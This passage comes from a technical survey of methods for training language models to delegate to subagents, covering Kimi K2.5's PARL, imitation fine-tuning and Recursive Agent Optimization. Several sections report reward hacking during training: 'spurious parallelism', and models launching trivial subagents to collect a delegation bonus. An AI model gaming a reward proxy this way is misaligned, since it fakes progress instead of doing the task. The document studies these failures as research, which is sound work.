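*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator can search the web, read pages and run code, and it has two more tools for delegating work. `create_subagent` takes a name and a system prompt that defines the subagent's role. `assign_task` sends a written task to a subagent, which returns a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator can assign many tasks at once. Subagents can also search and browse, but the prompt does not mention them creating their own subagents, so the swarm appears to run at depth 1.

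The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* describes a demonstration in which K2.5 had to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. It created 100 subagents to do the research in parallel, then compiled their results into a table. Delegating in words is practical here because each subtask is a whole research job, so writing 100 short requests takes little work compared with the research itself.

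Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints, versions of the model saved earlier in training. The orchestrator receives their replies as it would search results, and the tokens they wrote are excluded from the update. To save computing time, the Kimi Team started with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

The Kimi Team froze the subagents because the final outcome is a poor guide to what each of them did. Suppose an orchestrator divides a question into ten good subtasks, nine subagents answer correctly, one misreads a web page, and the final answer is wrong. Updating every instance would make the nine correct searches less likely. Freezing the subagents prevents this, but the update still makes the orchestrator's sensible division of the task less likely. Freezing also makes training more stable, since an orchestrator can't easily learn what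 to expect from subagents that are changing at the same time. Other methods train all levels together despite these difficulties.

PARL counts as explicit recursive training, but it trains the model only to assign subtasks. Any skill at receiving them has to come from the rest of the model's training.

For a task $x$ and a result $y$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

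The last term scores the final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks they complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

The completion bonus addresses what the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator earns the bonus for starting subagents by creating many of them without dividing the task meaningfully. Rewarding finished subtasks discourages subtasks that are impossible or too vague to finish. It does less to discourage trivial ones, such as looking up today's date, because subagents can finish those too. Only $r_{\text{perf}}$ depends on whether the finished subtasks were useful.

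Zhang breaks orchestration into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which one to use, how to communicate with it, how to combine the results, and when to stop. PARL's two bonuses mostly concern starting subagents, so the task outcome is the orchestrator's only training signal for combining results. Gao and colleagues found that orchestrators were weakest at this step. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop, though the survey doesn't claim to be exhaustive. This gap may help explain why some models build far larger trees of subagents than a task needs.

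### How the training counts time

The Kimi Team limits how long an attempt can take, but counts only the steps that determine how long a user would wait. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that work at the same time. If the orchestrator takes $u_t$ steps in stage $t$ (usually one) and subagent $i$ takes $v_{t,i}$, the number of critical steps over all $T$ stages is

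$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i v_{t,i}.$$

Suppose the orchestrator runs one search, starts four subagents that need 8, 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then uses one more step to check the result. The agents take 63 steps in total, but the attempt has only 33 critical steps: the orchestrator's 3 plus the longest subagent's 30. Splitting the longest subtask into two of 15 steps would reduce this to 18, while splitting the shortest would not change it. If the orchestrator started the same four subagents one after another, each would need its own stage, and the attempt would have 66 critical steps. With a limit of 40 critical steps, the parallel attempt could finish but the sequential one could not, even though both divided the task the same way.

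Moonshot AI says in its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, that it added this limit to make sequential execution impractical. The limit applies in evaluation as well as in training. It can therefore keep favoring parallel work after the two bonuses are gone, so the last phase of PARL is not equivalent to ordinary training with an outcome reward.

The training tasks also encourage delegation. The Kimi Team wrote prompts that call for many independent searches or several lines of reasoning, and added jobs such as analyzing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to finish these within the limits. The prompts do not tell the model to work in parallel, and Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes the model as learning on its own that splitting up the work is faster. But the developers chose these tasks, gave the model tools for delegation,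 and rewarded it for using them. Although this is a good way to teach delegation, it is poor evidence that the model would have learned to delegate without such training.

Accuracy and the average amount of parallel work both rose during training. The bonus directly rewarded part of the increase in parallel work, so the two trends can't show whether working in parallel caused the gain in accuracy. A run with the same tasks and limits but no bonuses would help answer that question.

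### Serial collapse

The bonus for starting subagents is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator defaults to working as a single agent. The Kimi Team defines this collapse as a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves even though a very different one would be better.

The earlier formula for how an outcome reward affects splitting shows how this can happen. Early in training, the orchestrator writes poor subtasks and its subagents are small, so delegation may well lower its success rate. Say it succeeds in 30% of the attempts in which it delegates and 40% of those in which it works alone. An outcome reward then makes delegation rarer, and the model never gets the practice that might have raised the 30% to 60%. K2.5's training algorithm also compares each reward with the group's mean, so a bonus $b$ for every attempt that delegates changes the average sum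 of advantages for those attempts to

$$(G-1)\,p\,(1-p)\,(q_s - q_d + b).$$

With $b = 0.2$, the last factor changes from −0.1 to +0.1, so training favors delegation. If practice raises the success rate to 60%, the developers can remove the bonus and the outcome reward alone will keep favoring delegation. The bonus also helps when every attempt at a task fails, because the attempts that delegated still earn more reward than those that did not.

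The factor $p(1-p)$ still applies, so the bonus has little effect on a model that almost never starts a subagent. The same factor also slows unlearning. If the bonus has pushed delegation to 99% of attempts and delegating turns out not to help, an outcome reward will at first reduce delegation as slowly as it would increase helpful delegation from 1%. A developer who ends training soon after withdrawing the bonus could therefore get a model that delegates too much. It is unknown whether this happened to any released model.

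Descriptions of serial collapse differ in ways that matter for claim A. In the technical report, the orchestrator works alone. On Moonshot AI's help page, it hands everything to a single subagent. The Decoder describes it as falling back on sequential execution. In the spam count, an agent working alone could read 2,000 messages at a time and keep a running total, or an orchestrator could give the same batches to subagents one after another. Both would look like serial collapse, even though both would have decomposed the task. Only an orchestrator that passes the whole file to one subagent has failed to decompose it.

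Working in sequence is also sometimes the right choice. In the DeepDive question about a heart doctor from an unnamed country, an agent that first identifies the country has far fewer doctors to check. Searching for both at once could waste most of the search for the doctor.

Serial collapse is therefore a failure to work in parallel, and it does not prove that models cannot decompose tasks. It does count somewhat against the idea that ordinary training is enough to make a model *delegate*. The Kimi Team's previous model could already carry out hundreds of steps in sequence, yet the team still saw a need to reward the new model for creating subagents. But the team gives no figures for how often the collapse occurred without that bonus, so this evidence is more of an engineering judgment than a measurement.

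### The gains over a single agent

The main results compare K2.5 with and without its swarm on three benchmarks. BrowseComp consists of hard research questions for agents with web access, and WideSearch tests how well agents gather large amounts of information. The In-house Swarm Bench is Moonshot's own set of very large tasks, such as reading more than 100 documents.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent that clears its history | Agent swarm |
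|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

Simply deleting a single agent's history whenever it became too long produced about 80% of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp that the Kimi Team highlights, from 60.6 to 78.4. The agent that scored 60.6 had no way to manage its context window, and any attempt that exceeded 256,000 tokens counted as a failure. When the harness deleted the history, the single agent scored 74.9, a gain of 14.3 points. The remaining 3.5 points are less certain because each setting was run only once.

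The step limits also differed. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps and each subagent 100, so an orchestrator with ten subagents could use more than 1,000 steps in total. The orchestrator's low limit nearly forces it to delegate, since few hard research questions can be answered in 15 steps. The Kimi Team does show that the swarm used fewer critical steps than the agent that clears its history and still outperformed it, but that count leaves out most of the subagents' work.

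Moonshot reports no comparison with a single agent that manages its context on the other two benchmarks. The In-house Swarm Bench also favors the swarm by design, since its tasks suit parallel work. The WideSearch gain of 6.3 points is perhaps the most useful of the three, because it is an average over four runs on a benchmark that Moonshot did not write.

The claim that the swarm is up to 4.5 times faster also comes from WideSearch, where the Kimi Team measured the time needed to reach a given score. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. The swarm was therefore about 3 times faster at the lowest target and about 4.5 times faster at the highest. Moonshot AI's launch post also mentions an 80% reduction in running time in internal tests, which would make the swarm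 five times faster, presumably on other tasks.

These are savings in waiting time. Ten subagents working in parallel can finish sooner than one agent even if they do as much work in total, or more. Moonshot AI warns customers on its help page that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

The same help page has very different BrowseComp figures, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm. The improvement is almost the same size as in the technical report, but both scores are about 45 points lower. An earlier checkpoint or a much tighter step limit could explain the lower scores, but Moonshot doesn't say why they differ. Zhang treats the company's figures for the size of its swarms as claims about deployment that nobody has independently reproduced, and the same caution applies to the performance figures.

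Even if the numbers are all correct, they measure the effect of the swarm, not of the training. Both columns appear to use the same K2.5 weights, taken after PARL training, so in the earlier notation the Kimi Team compares $S(m_2,h_d)$ with $S(m_2,h_f)$. Testing Claim B requires a comparison with $m_1$, the model before PARL, but the table does not include it. If $m_1$ had scored 77 on BrowseComp in the same swarm harness, the training would have added little, whereas a score of 50 would have meant the training was essential.

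The Kimi Team could probably run this test without training anything new. The frozen subagents run on intermediate checkpoints, and a checkpoint from before PARL could serve as the orchestrator.

### Later Kimi models

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and raised the swarm's limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes the new swarm as based on K2.5's research preview and better at combining different kinds of work, such as searching broadly, then researching in depth and writing a document. A separate preview feature, Claw Groups, lets agents from other developers join the swarm.

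The higher limits are what the harness permits, and they don't measure how well the model uses it. They allow more subagents but, at full use, fewer steps for each on average. If each model used all its subagents and steps, a subagent would get an average of 15 steps with K2.5 and 13 with K2.6.

BrowseComp scores improved as well. According to The Decoder, Moonshot reports 83.2 for K2.6, and the software vendor Verdent lists 86.3 for K2.6's swarm. The 83.2 is probably for a single agent that manages its context. If so, the swarm added 3.1 points, about as much as it added to K2.5 on the same basis. The single agent would have improved by 8.3 points between the two releases and the swarm by 7.9, suggesting that the swarm improved mostly because the underlying model did, with little sign that the model became better at delegating.

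On the help page, Moonshot AI says K2.6 uses PARL and repeats the claim that the swarm is up to 4.5 times faster. The figure is the same as K2.5's, so it may be the old measurement. Moonshot has not explained how K2.6's training differed from K2.5's, and K2.6 could have inherited much of its delegation from the earlier model. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a product page that offers a swarm version of Kimi K3, also mentions PARL and lists the same limits as for K2.6. Moonshot has apparently kept the method, or at least its results, through three releases.

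Kimi K2.6 had therefore been trained to delegate before it did poorly in Sandlund's harness. One informal observation can't establish how narrow that training was, but it shows why a gain in Moonshot's own harness is weak evidence of a general skill.

### Closed models as a control group

Testing claim A requires a model that has had ordinary reinforcement learning on tool use but no training on delegation. Researchers who test a commercial model usually can't tell whether it was trained this way.

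How much this matters depends on how common such training is. Suppose 80% of models with only ordinary training would delegate sensibly if claim A is true and 10% if it is false, while 90% of explicitly trained models would do so in either case. Seeing a model delegate sensibly would raise a 50% belief in claim A to 89% if the model certainly had no explicit training, but only to 57% if there is a 70% chance that it did. In the second case, seeing the model fail to delegate sensibly would lower the belief from 50% to 28%, so failures are more informative than successes with closed models.

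By this reasoning, the unprompted delegation that Smyth and colleagues saw in Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 is good evidence that these models can use subagents without a user's instruction, but only weak evidence that ordinary training taught them to. The same applies to Opus 4.6, which divided documents by range in Sandlund's harness.

Even if a developer says it never ran anything like PARL, its model may have learned to delegate by imitation. The Kimi Team, for example, built K2.5's supervised fine-tuning data from the outputs of K2, K2 Thinking and several in-house expert models. If such outputs include delegation, the new model can learn to delegate before its own reinforcement learning begins. Pre-training text could have a similar effect, since the web now contains many discussions of agents and subagents.

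The line between ordinary and explicit training is also hard to draw. The Kimi Team's training system includes a proxy that records what a model does in external programs, so the model can learn from environments the team did not build. If a developer trains a model this way in a coding product that has a tool for starting subagents, an outcome reward will affect how the model uses that tool. The model would practice delegation thousands of times, even though no one had designed a reward for it. Whether this counts as ordinary training is partly a matter of definition, but it does not meet claim A's condition that the model has had no training in delegation.

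To test whether models learn to delegate without explicit training, researchers need a model whose training history is known. Open weights are not enough, since Kimi K2.5's weights are public and it is the clearest case of a model explicitly trained to delegate. Researchers could take a base model, train one copy by reinforcement learning with tools but no way to call other models, and then give it a delegation tool for the first time. A second copy, given the same delegation tool without the reinforcement learning, would show how much of the behavior was already there. Both copies would have seen the same text about agents in pre-training, so any difference between them would come from the training on tools.

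## Training recursion by imitation

The most direct way to train a model to delegate is to show it how. A stronger model, or a program, produces trajectories in which an orchestrator splits tasks well, and supervised fine-tuning makes another model more likely to write the same things. If $a_t$ is what the orchestrator wrote on turn $t$ and $h_t$ is everything that came before it, training minimizes

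$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

A request to start a subagent is part of $a_t$. The subagent's reply is already recorded in $h_{t+1}$, so no subagents have to run during training. If the demonstrations include the subagents' work, each subagent's trajectory is a separate training example.

Imitation avoids two problems with outcome rewards. The model doesn't have to find a good task split by chance, and a late mistake doesn't count against a sensible split at the start. But imitation trains the model only on situations its demonstrator encountered. If no subagent in the demonstrations runs out of space, the model gets no practice at recovering when one does.

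Since the researchers know exactly what they added to the model, they can compare the trained model with the version before training, as claim B requires. The amount of data might also be relevant to claim A. If a model needs only a few examples, perhaps it already had the skill.

### A thousand trajectories

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, for their own harness. To collect demonstrations, they ran Qwen3-Coder-480B as the root on 750 English tasks from LongBenchPro, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. LongBenchPro is a long-context benchmark unrelated to their four test tasks. They discarded trajectories that scored zero or ended after one turn, which cut the set from 2,250 to 1,072. Each root turn in the remaining trajectories became a training example.

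The training data excludes the sub-calls because most are ordinary requests, such as labelling a batch of questions, that a general-purpose model can already handle. The hard part is deciding what to send. Excluding the sub-calls also reduces the compute needed for training, since a trajectory with hundreds of them may have only a few root turns. The whole run took 48 GPU-hours.

| Task | Qwen3-8B in the harness | After fine-tuning | Qwen3-Coder-480B in the harness |
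|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 26.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 2.0 | 14.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 24.0 | 32.0 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 4.3 | 5.2 | 23.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report a median relative gain of 28.3% over the untrained model's score in the same harness. In points, the gains range from 0.9 to 12. The gains on CodeQA and OOLONG are three and four questions out of 50, respectively, so either could be chance. The gain on BrowseComp-Plus is much less likely to be chance, since the trained model answered 21 of 150 questions correctly, compared with 3 for the untrained model.

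The extra accuracy did not require more spending, and on OOLONG the average cost per question fell from $0.19 to $0.04. The fine-tuned model also beat plain Qwen3-8B on every task, so these results satisfy the inequality for claim B, at least for a small model whose context window was too short for most of the inputs.

### Better splits or fewer mistakes

Qwen3-Coder often confused the harness's two closing tags, one for an answer and one for the name of a variable. It misused the answer tag in 16% of turns and the variable tag in 13%. At the first rate alone, a five-turn trajectory would average nearly one mistake. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program to find and patch common errors like these before training, and report that the patches led to much better performance.

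Some of the gain therefore came from learning to operate the harness, and the corrections came from people rather than from the larger model. The trained model also had little sophisticated splitting to imitate. Across their experiments, Zhang and colleagues saw no strategies more complicated than equal chunks and keyword searches. The system prompt already demonstrated chunking, and the score on OOLONG-Pairs barely improved after training.

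The gain on BrowseComp-Plus could come from the model learning to search more sensibly, or from it no longer ending its search early by writing a plan in the answer tag. Running the untrained model with the same patching program would help separate these explanations. If the fine-tuned model still did better, its remaining lead would have to come from better decisions or fewer errors of other kinds, such as broken code.

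### What a small training set can show

A thousand trajectories are very little compared with the text a model sees in pre-training, so it is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning brought out a skill that was already there. A more careful version of this argument needs a measure of how much the model learned from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one. They add up the model's loss $\ell$ on each of $n$ examples just before it learns from that example, then subtract the loss that the finished model, with weights $\theta^*$, would have on $n$ new ones:

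$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

The result, in bits, measures how much generalizable information the model learned from the data. Suppose an untrained model needs 100 bits to encode each demonstration and the trained model needs 50. If the loss falls steadily to 50 over the first 20 of 1,000 examples, the total is about 500 bits. If the loss takes all 1,000 examples to fall that far, the total is about 25,000 bits, even though both models end up equally good. The first case looks more like training brought out a skill the model already had, and the second looks more like the model learned a new one.

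The size of the training set can't distinguish these cases, because it is only an upper limit on how many examples the model needed. Training separate copies on 10, 100 and 1,000 trajectories would be more informative, but a quick early gain could still be misleading. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show that learning a format produces a burst of early progress separate from learning the skill. In RLM-Qwen3-8B, that burst could come mostly from learning the tags.

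If a model already knows 1,000 equally likely ways to handle a long document, picking one takes only about 10 bits of information. A single demonstration could supply those bits and completely change the model's behavior without teaching it any new way to split the document.

### Teaching a model to halve its document

Sandlund tested imitation in his two-tool harness, which untrained models mostly used badly. He fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on synthetic demonstrations for more than 3,700 problems, treating every agent in each demonstration as a training example. The documents were 4,000 to 14,000 tokens long, and the agents' context windows ranged from 3,000 to 12,000 tokens.

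For tasks where order doesn't matter, the demonstrations use repeated halving, called *tree reduce*. The agents at the bottom of the tree (the leaves) read the text, and each agent above them merges the results of its two subagents.

One training question is how many sections have more sentences with a proper noun than without one. Suppose the document has 8,000 tokens and three sections, and each agent has a 3,000-token window. The root splits the document in two, and each subagent splits its half again, so four leaves read 2,000 tokens each. The table gives the number of sentences with a proper noun, then the number without.

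| Agent | Section A | Section B | Section C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 30, 25 | – | – |
| Leaf 2 | 5, 15 | 20, 12 | – |
| Leaf 3 | – | 18, 22 | 6, 4 |
| Leaf 4 | – | – | 21, 29 |
| Left half | 35, 40 | 20, 12 | – |
| Right half | – | 18, 22 | 27, 33 |
| Root | 35, 40 | 38, 34 | 27, 33 |

Only section B qualifies, so the answer is 1. If each leaf had applied the original question to its own piece, the first three would each have returned a count of 1, and the root would have added these to get 3.

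The middle agents have to pass the root's request for two tallies down unchanged, so a mistake in the request's wording reaches every leaf. This is presumably why Sandlund gave root examples four times the weight in training.

Sentences that cross the cut between two leaves need care too. Suppose a sentence runs from token 1,950 to token 2,060. It starts in the first leaf's range, so that leaf handles it and reads 200 tokens past its range to see the end. The second leaf skips to the next sentence.

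For tasks where order matters, the demonstrations use a *sequential fold*. For example, to track a running total that resets at certain records, the first agent reads a slice, reaches a total of 17, and starts a successor on the rest of the document with 17 as its starting value. When the last agent finishes, each agent returns the final answer to the agent that started it. The agents can't work in parallel, and an error in one slice can affect everything after it.

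### Results by length

Sandlund tested the model with 8,000 tokens per agent, on documents up to about 23 times longer than any in training. GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen model read the whole document directly. OOLONG-synth is the part of Oolong with questions about totals and comparisons over classification datasets. RULER, an older benchmark, consists mostly of searches for hidden facts.

| Benchmark and model | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
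|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-synth, fine-tuned Qwen | 0.606 | 0.540 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.464 | 0.470 |
| OOLONG-synth, GPT-5.4 | 0.718 | 0.666 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
| OOLONG-synth, untrained Qwen | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.388 | – | – | – |
| RULER, fine-tuned Qwen | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.858 |
| RULER, GPT-5.4 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| RULER, untrained Qwen | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.938 | – | – | – |

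Sandlund concludes that his fine-tuned model performs as well as GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth documents longer than 40,000 tokens. That is plausible but not well established, because each score comes from 30 questions and the difference between two scores could have a standard error as large as 0.13. His model was slightly ahead at 80,000 tokens and 0.09 behind at 160,000. It caught up because GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy as the documents grew. Still, it is impressive that a small model came this close while no agent held more than 8,000 tokens.

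The comparison with untrained Qwen is more informative about claim B, though it covers only three lengths because the service Sandlund used limited the context window to 64,000 tokens. Training and the harness made little difference at 20,000 tokens but added about 15 points at 40,000. It would be useful to know whether untrained Qwen does equally well in the RLM harness, where it could write a loop, because if so, developers could get the same benefit without training.

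On RULER, the fine-tuned model found the hidden facts in all eight search tasks at every length. All of its decline between 10,000 and 320,000 tokens came from two of the other five tasks. One of them, variable tracking, needs a fold, and its score fell from 1.00 to 0.64. If the number of handovers doubles with the length of the document, a constant error rate per handover that gives 0.64 at 320,000 tokens would give 0.80 at 160,000 and 0.89 at 80,000. The actual scores were 0.84 and 0.92. This pattern is consistent with small errors accumulating along a chain, but with five problems per length it could be a coincidence.

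Common-word counting did much worse, falling from 1.00 to 0.18. The model has to name the most frequent words in a long list, and Sandlund attributes the drop to the lossy way it chose to combine the counts. Suppose a common word occurs 30 times. If the list is split between two leaves, the word occurs about 15 times in each and stands out. If the list is split among 64, the word usually occurs once or not at all in each, like the filler words, so a leaf that reports only its most frequent words may drop it. The demonstrations for a similar training task also used shortened tallies, so the model probably learned to do this from them. Full tallies would avoid the loss but might not fit in 8,000 tokens. With a code environment, a few lines of Python would count the words exactly.

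The training tasks also resemble the tests in form. They include labelling items and totalling the labels, finding hidden facts, tracking variables and ranking words by frequency. Sandlund wrote independent questions and doesn't claim full generalization. The results show that the model can apply learned patterns to much longer documents, but leave open whether it could find a new way to split a task.

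### Why reinforcement learning did not help

Sandlund preferred imitation because models rarely split tasks on their own, and he judged that reinforcement learning on a modest budget explores too little to overcome this.

GRPO is also hard to apply to subagents because it needs several attempts at the same task. Two roots may give their subagents different tasks, by splitting a document in different places or assigning different tallies. A developer could run each subtask several times to form groups. For a tree of 127 agents, 64 of them leaves, eight attempts per agent would take over 1,000 runs, not counting any new subagents those attempts start.

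Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, when the model could already split documents. A language model graded the subagents' work, as in Recursive Agent Optimization. The results varied widely, and the model settled on simpler strategies that lowered overall performance. He thinks reinforcement learning could still teach recovery from errors and improve generalization, given proper groups for subagents and more computing power. Because he tested only one setup on a small budget, his failure doesn't show that the method fails in general.

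### The models behind the demonstrations

Sandlund's synthetic data came from Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. One could object that these models could already write good decompositions, so the fine-tuning only copied an existing skill into a smaller model.

This is a fair objection to using the result as evidence that recursive training can push the best models further. It is a weaker objection to claim B for Qwen itself, which did gain something on longer documents. It also doesn't follow that the Claude models would split documents this well on their own, because Sandlund chose the strategies, and writing a demonstration of a known strategy is easier than choosing one in the middle of a task. A fairer test of the objection would run one of these models in his harness with no advice, then with tree reduce and the fold explained in the prompt.

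The stronger model's contribution is easier to see in the follow-up to the RLM paper. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate data from eight benchmarks. For each benchmark, it looked for a program that would split the task well, then invented tasks with different content that the same program could solve. The program served as a hint for producing demonstrations. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on 8,015 root trajectories from these demonstrations, plus a smaller set from subagents, produced RLM-27B. It averaged 58.5 on the benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for the original model in the same harness.

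Reinforcement learning on the same invented tasks, without the hints, reached 52.9. The untrained model delegated in 43% of its test runs, compared with 45% after reinforcement learning and 97% after imitation. Rewarding outcomes therefore improved scores without making delegation much more common, so the model trained by imitation probably learned to delegate almost every time from Opus's programs. As with RLM-Qwen3-8B, some of the gain may not come from better splits, since a third of the untrained model's runs reached the 40-turn limit, compared with 1% of RLM-27B's.

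Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a hint could replace demonstrations. They chose 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and joined random sets of four into chains, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. The model finished 55.2% of the chains when it worked through all four tasks in one trajectory, compared with about 90% expected if chaining made the tasks no harder. A better strategy is to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the model.

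| Model | No advice | Hint to hand on the rest | Fine-tuned on demonstrations of handing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

The hint lowered both models' scores, while demonstrations raised RLM-27B's by 22 points. So RLM-27B needed to learn more than that it should delegate, although a better-worded hint might have worked. The demonstrations did not help Qwen3.8-27B, presumably because it was unreliable at the individual tasks. If a model can't solve a task, delegating it to a fresh copy of the same model usually doesn't help.

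## Training recursion by reinforcement learning

A model trained by imitation learns only the ways of splitting a task that its demonstrator used. With reinforcement learning, the model tries its own splits and learns from the results. Assigning credit within a run is hard, though, because a program can usually check only the answer to the root task. A single run may contain fifty subagents working on subtasks that the model created during the run, and those subtasks have no reference answers.

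The Kimi Team avoided this by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator. Gandhi and colleagues (not the Gandhi behind the Countdown experiments) train every instance in their May 2026 method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO).

### One model at every node

An RAO agent works in a Python session and can call a function that starts another instance of the same model on a subtask. A parent can start several subagents at once, or wait for one result before writing the next subtask. A subagent can return any Python object, such as a list of names or a table of counts, which the parent can process in code. The harness closely resembles the RLM's. It differs mainly in allowing parallel calls and deeper recursion, with a limit of 12 levels in one test.

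Each run produces a tree of model instances, each with its own task and trajectory. The instances share weights, so one run trains the model both to write subtasks and to carry them out. Subtasks are often easier than the root task, so the model can learn from them while the root task is still too hard. If the model solves the root task in 2% of attempts and an average subtask in 40%, eight runs with ten subagents each will usually contain no success at the root but about 32 among the subagents.

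### The reward for each node

Let $s(X)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how well a node did its own task $X$, and let $C(X)$ be the subtasks it delegated. The node's reward is

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c).$$

The second term is a delegation bonus, which is zero for a node without subagents. The score $s$ can come from an exact check or a language model judge. If neither is available, every node can use the root's result instead.

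Suppose $\lambda = 0.4$ and a node starts three subagents, two of which succeed. The bonus is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. The node's total reward is about 1.27 if it solves its own task and 0.27 if it doesn't. A node that solves its task without subagents gets a reward of 1.

The bonus depends on the share of subagents that succeed. A simpler rule would pay 0.4 for every success. The table compares the two.

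| Subagents | Successes | Bonus for success rate | Bonus for number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Three useful ones | 2 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| The same three and seven trivial ones | 9 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Ten trivial ones | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

If the bonus grows with the number of successes, a node that cannot solve its own task can start ten subagents on trivial subtasks and receive a bonus of 4, four times the reward for solving the task. Basing the bonus on the success rate instead caps it at 0.4, so adding subagents soon stops increasing it.

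Gandhi and colleagues tried both reward rules in runs of 50 updates. When they rewarded the number of successes, the model launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, each update took longer, and the success rate collapsed after update 40. Training stayed stable when they rewarded the success rate.

A bonus based on the success rate still leaves some incentive to delegate needlessly, since one trivial subtask raises a successful node's reward from 1 to 1.4. Gandhi and colleagues do not mention reducing the bonus during training, as the Kimi Team did. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.4, a model that could solve every task alone for a reward of 1 would earn more by delegating, even if it then succeeded only 70% of the time, provided its subagents always succeeded (0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1). A constant bonus is therefore best suited to tasks that almost always need delegation.

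### From rewards to updates

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but two runs rarely produce the same subtasks. RAO instead compares every node with the *roots* of the other runs. For each root task the model produces $G$ trees (eight in the experiments), and a trajectory $\tau$ in tree $g$ has the advantage

$$A(\tau) = R(\tau) - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} R_{\text{root}}^{(g')}.$$

This is called a leave-one-out baseline, because the average leaves out the tree that contains $\tau$.

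Suppose $\lambda = 0$ and four of the eight runs solve the root task. In one of the failed runs, nine subagents searched correctly and a tenth misread a web page. Four of the other seven runs succeeded, so the baseline is 4/7, or 0.57. The nine good searches each have an advantage of +0.43, while the bad search and the root each have −0.57. The update thus makes good searches more likely even though the run failed, which a single outcome reward for the whole tree would not do. It still makes the root's division of the task less likely, even if that division was sensible. A delegation bonus would reduce this penalty.

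The baseline does not bias the update, because it depends only on the other runs, which the model samples independently. But it can be a poor reference for scoring subtasks. When the root task almost never succeeds, the baseline is near zero, so solving even a trivial subtask earns an advantage of nearly 1. A solved subtask has almost no advantage when the root task nearly always succeeds. Gandhi and colleagues concede that other baselines might be less noisy, but theirs needs no extra runs and no second model to estimate values.

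The last component is a weight for each depth. A batch might contain 8 roots, 40 nodes at depth 1 and 152 at depth 2. If every trajectory counted equally, the roots would make up 4% of the update, and the model would learn little about the first split, on which everything else depends. With $N$ trajectories in total, $N_d$ of them at depth $d$, and a maximum depth of $D$, each trajectory has the weight

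$$w_d = \frac{N}{(D+1)\,N_d}.$$

In this batch, each root has a weight of 8.3, each node at depth 1 has 1.7, and each node at depth 2 has 0.44, so each depth contributes a third of the total weight.

### Three experiments

Gandhi and colleagues compared recursive agents with flat agents that they also trained by reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Model | Context window in training / testing | Flat | Recursive |
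|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | Qwen3-4B | 8K / 8K | 0% | 88% |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | Qwen3-4B | 40K / 256K | 20% | 88% |
| Oolong-Real | Qwen3-VL-30B | 32K / 256K | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | Qwen3-4B | 40K / 256K | 0.24 | 0.40 |

TextCraft-Synth is a version of the TextCraft crafting game with invented items, which lets researchers make the crafting trees as deep as they like. The recursive and flat agents both trained only on medium tasks, where the tree under the target item has four to six levels. Hard tasks have seven to nine levels, so a flat agent must carry out a longer plan than any it trained on. A recursive agent can delegate the ingredients, whose trees are shallower, and after a few such steps each instance has a task like those in training. With ample context, the recursive agent solved 96% of tasks across all difficulties, and the flat agent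 solved 73%. On easy tasks, the flat agent did nearly as well as the recursive one, solving 97% compared with 100%.

On the hard tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took more steps than the flat agent (694 versus 252) but finished sooner (73 seconds versus 180) because its subagents worked in parallel. Across the benchmark, 84% of its calls to subagents ran concurrently.

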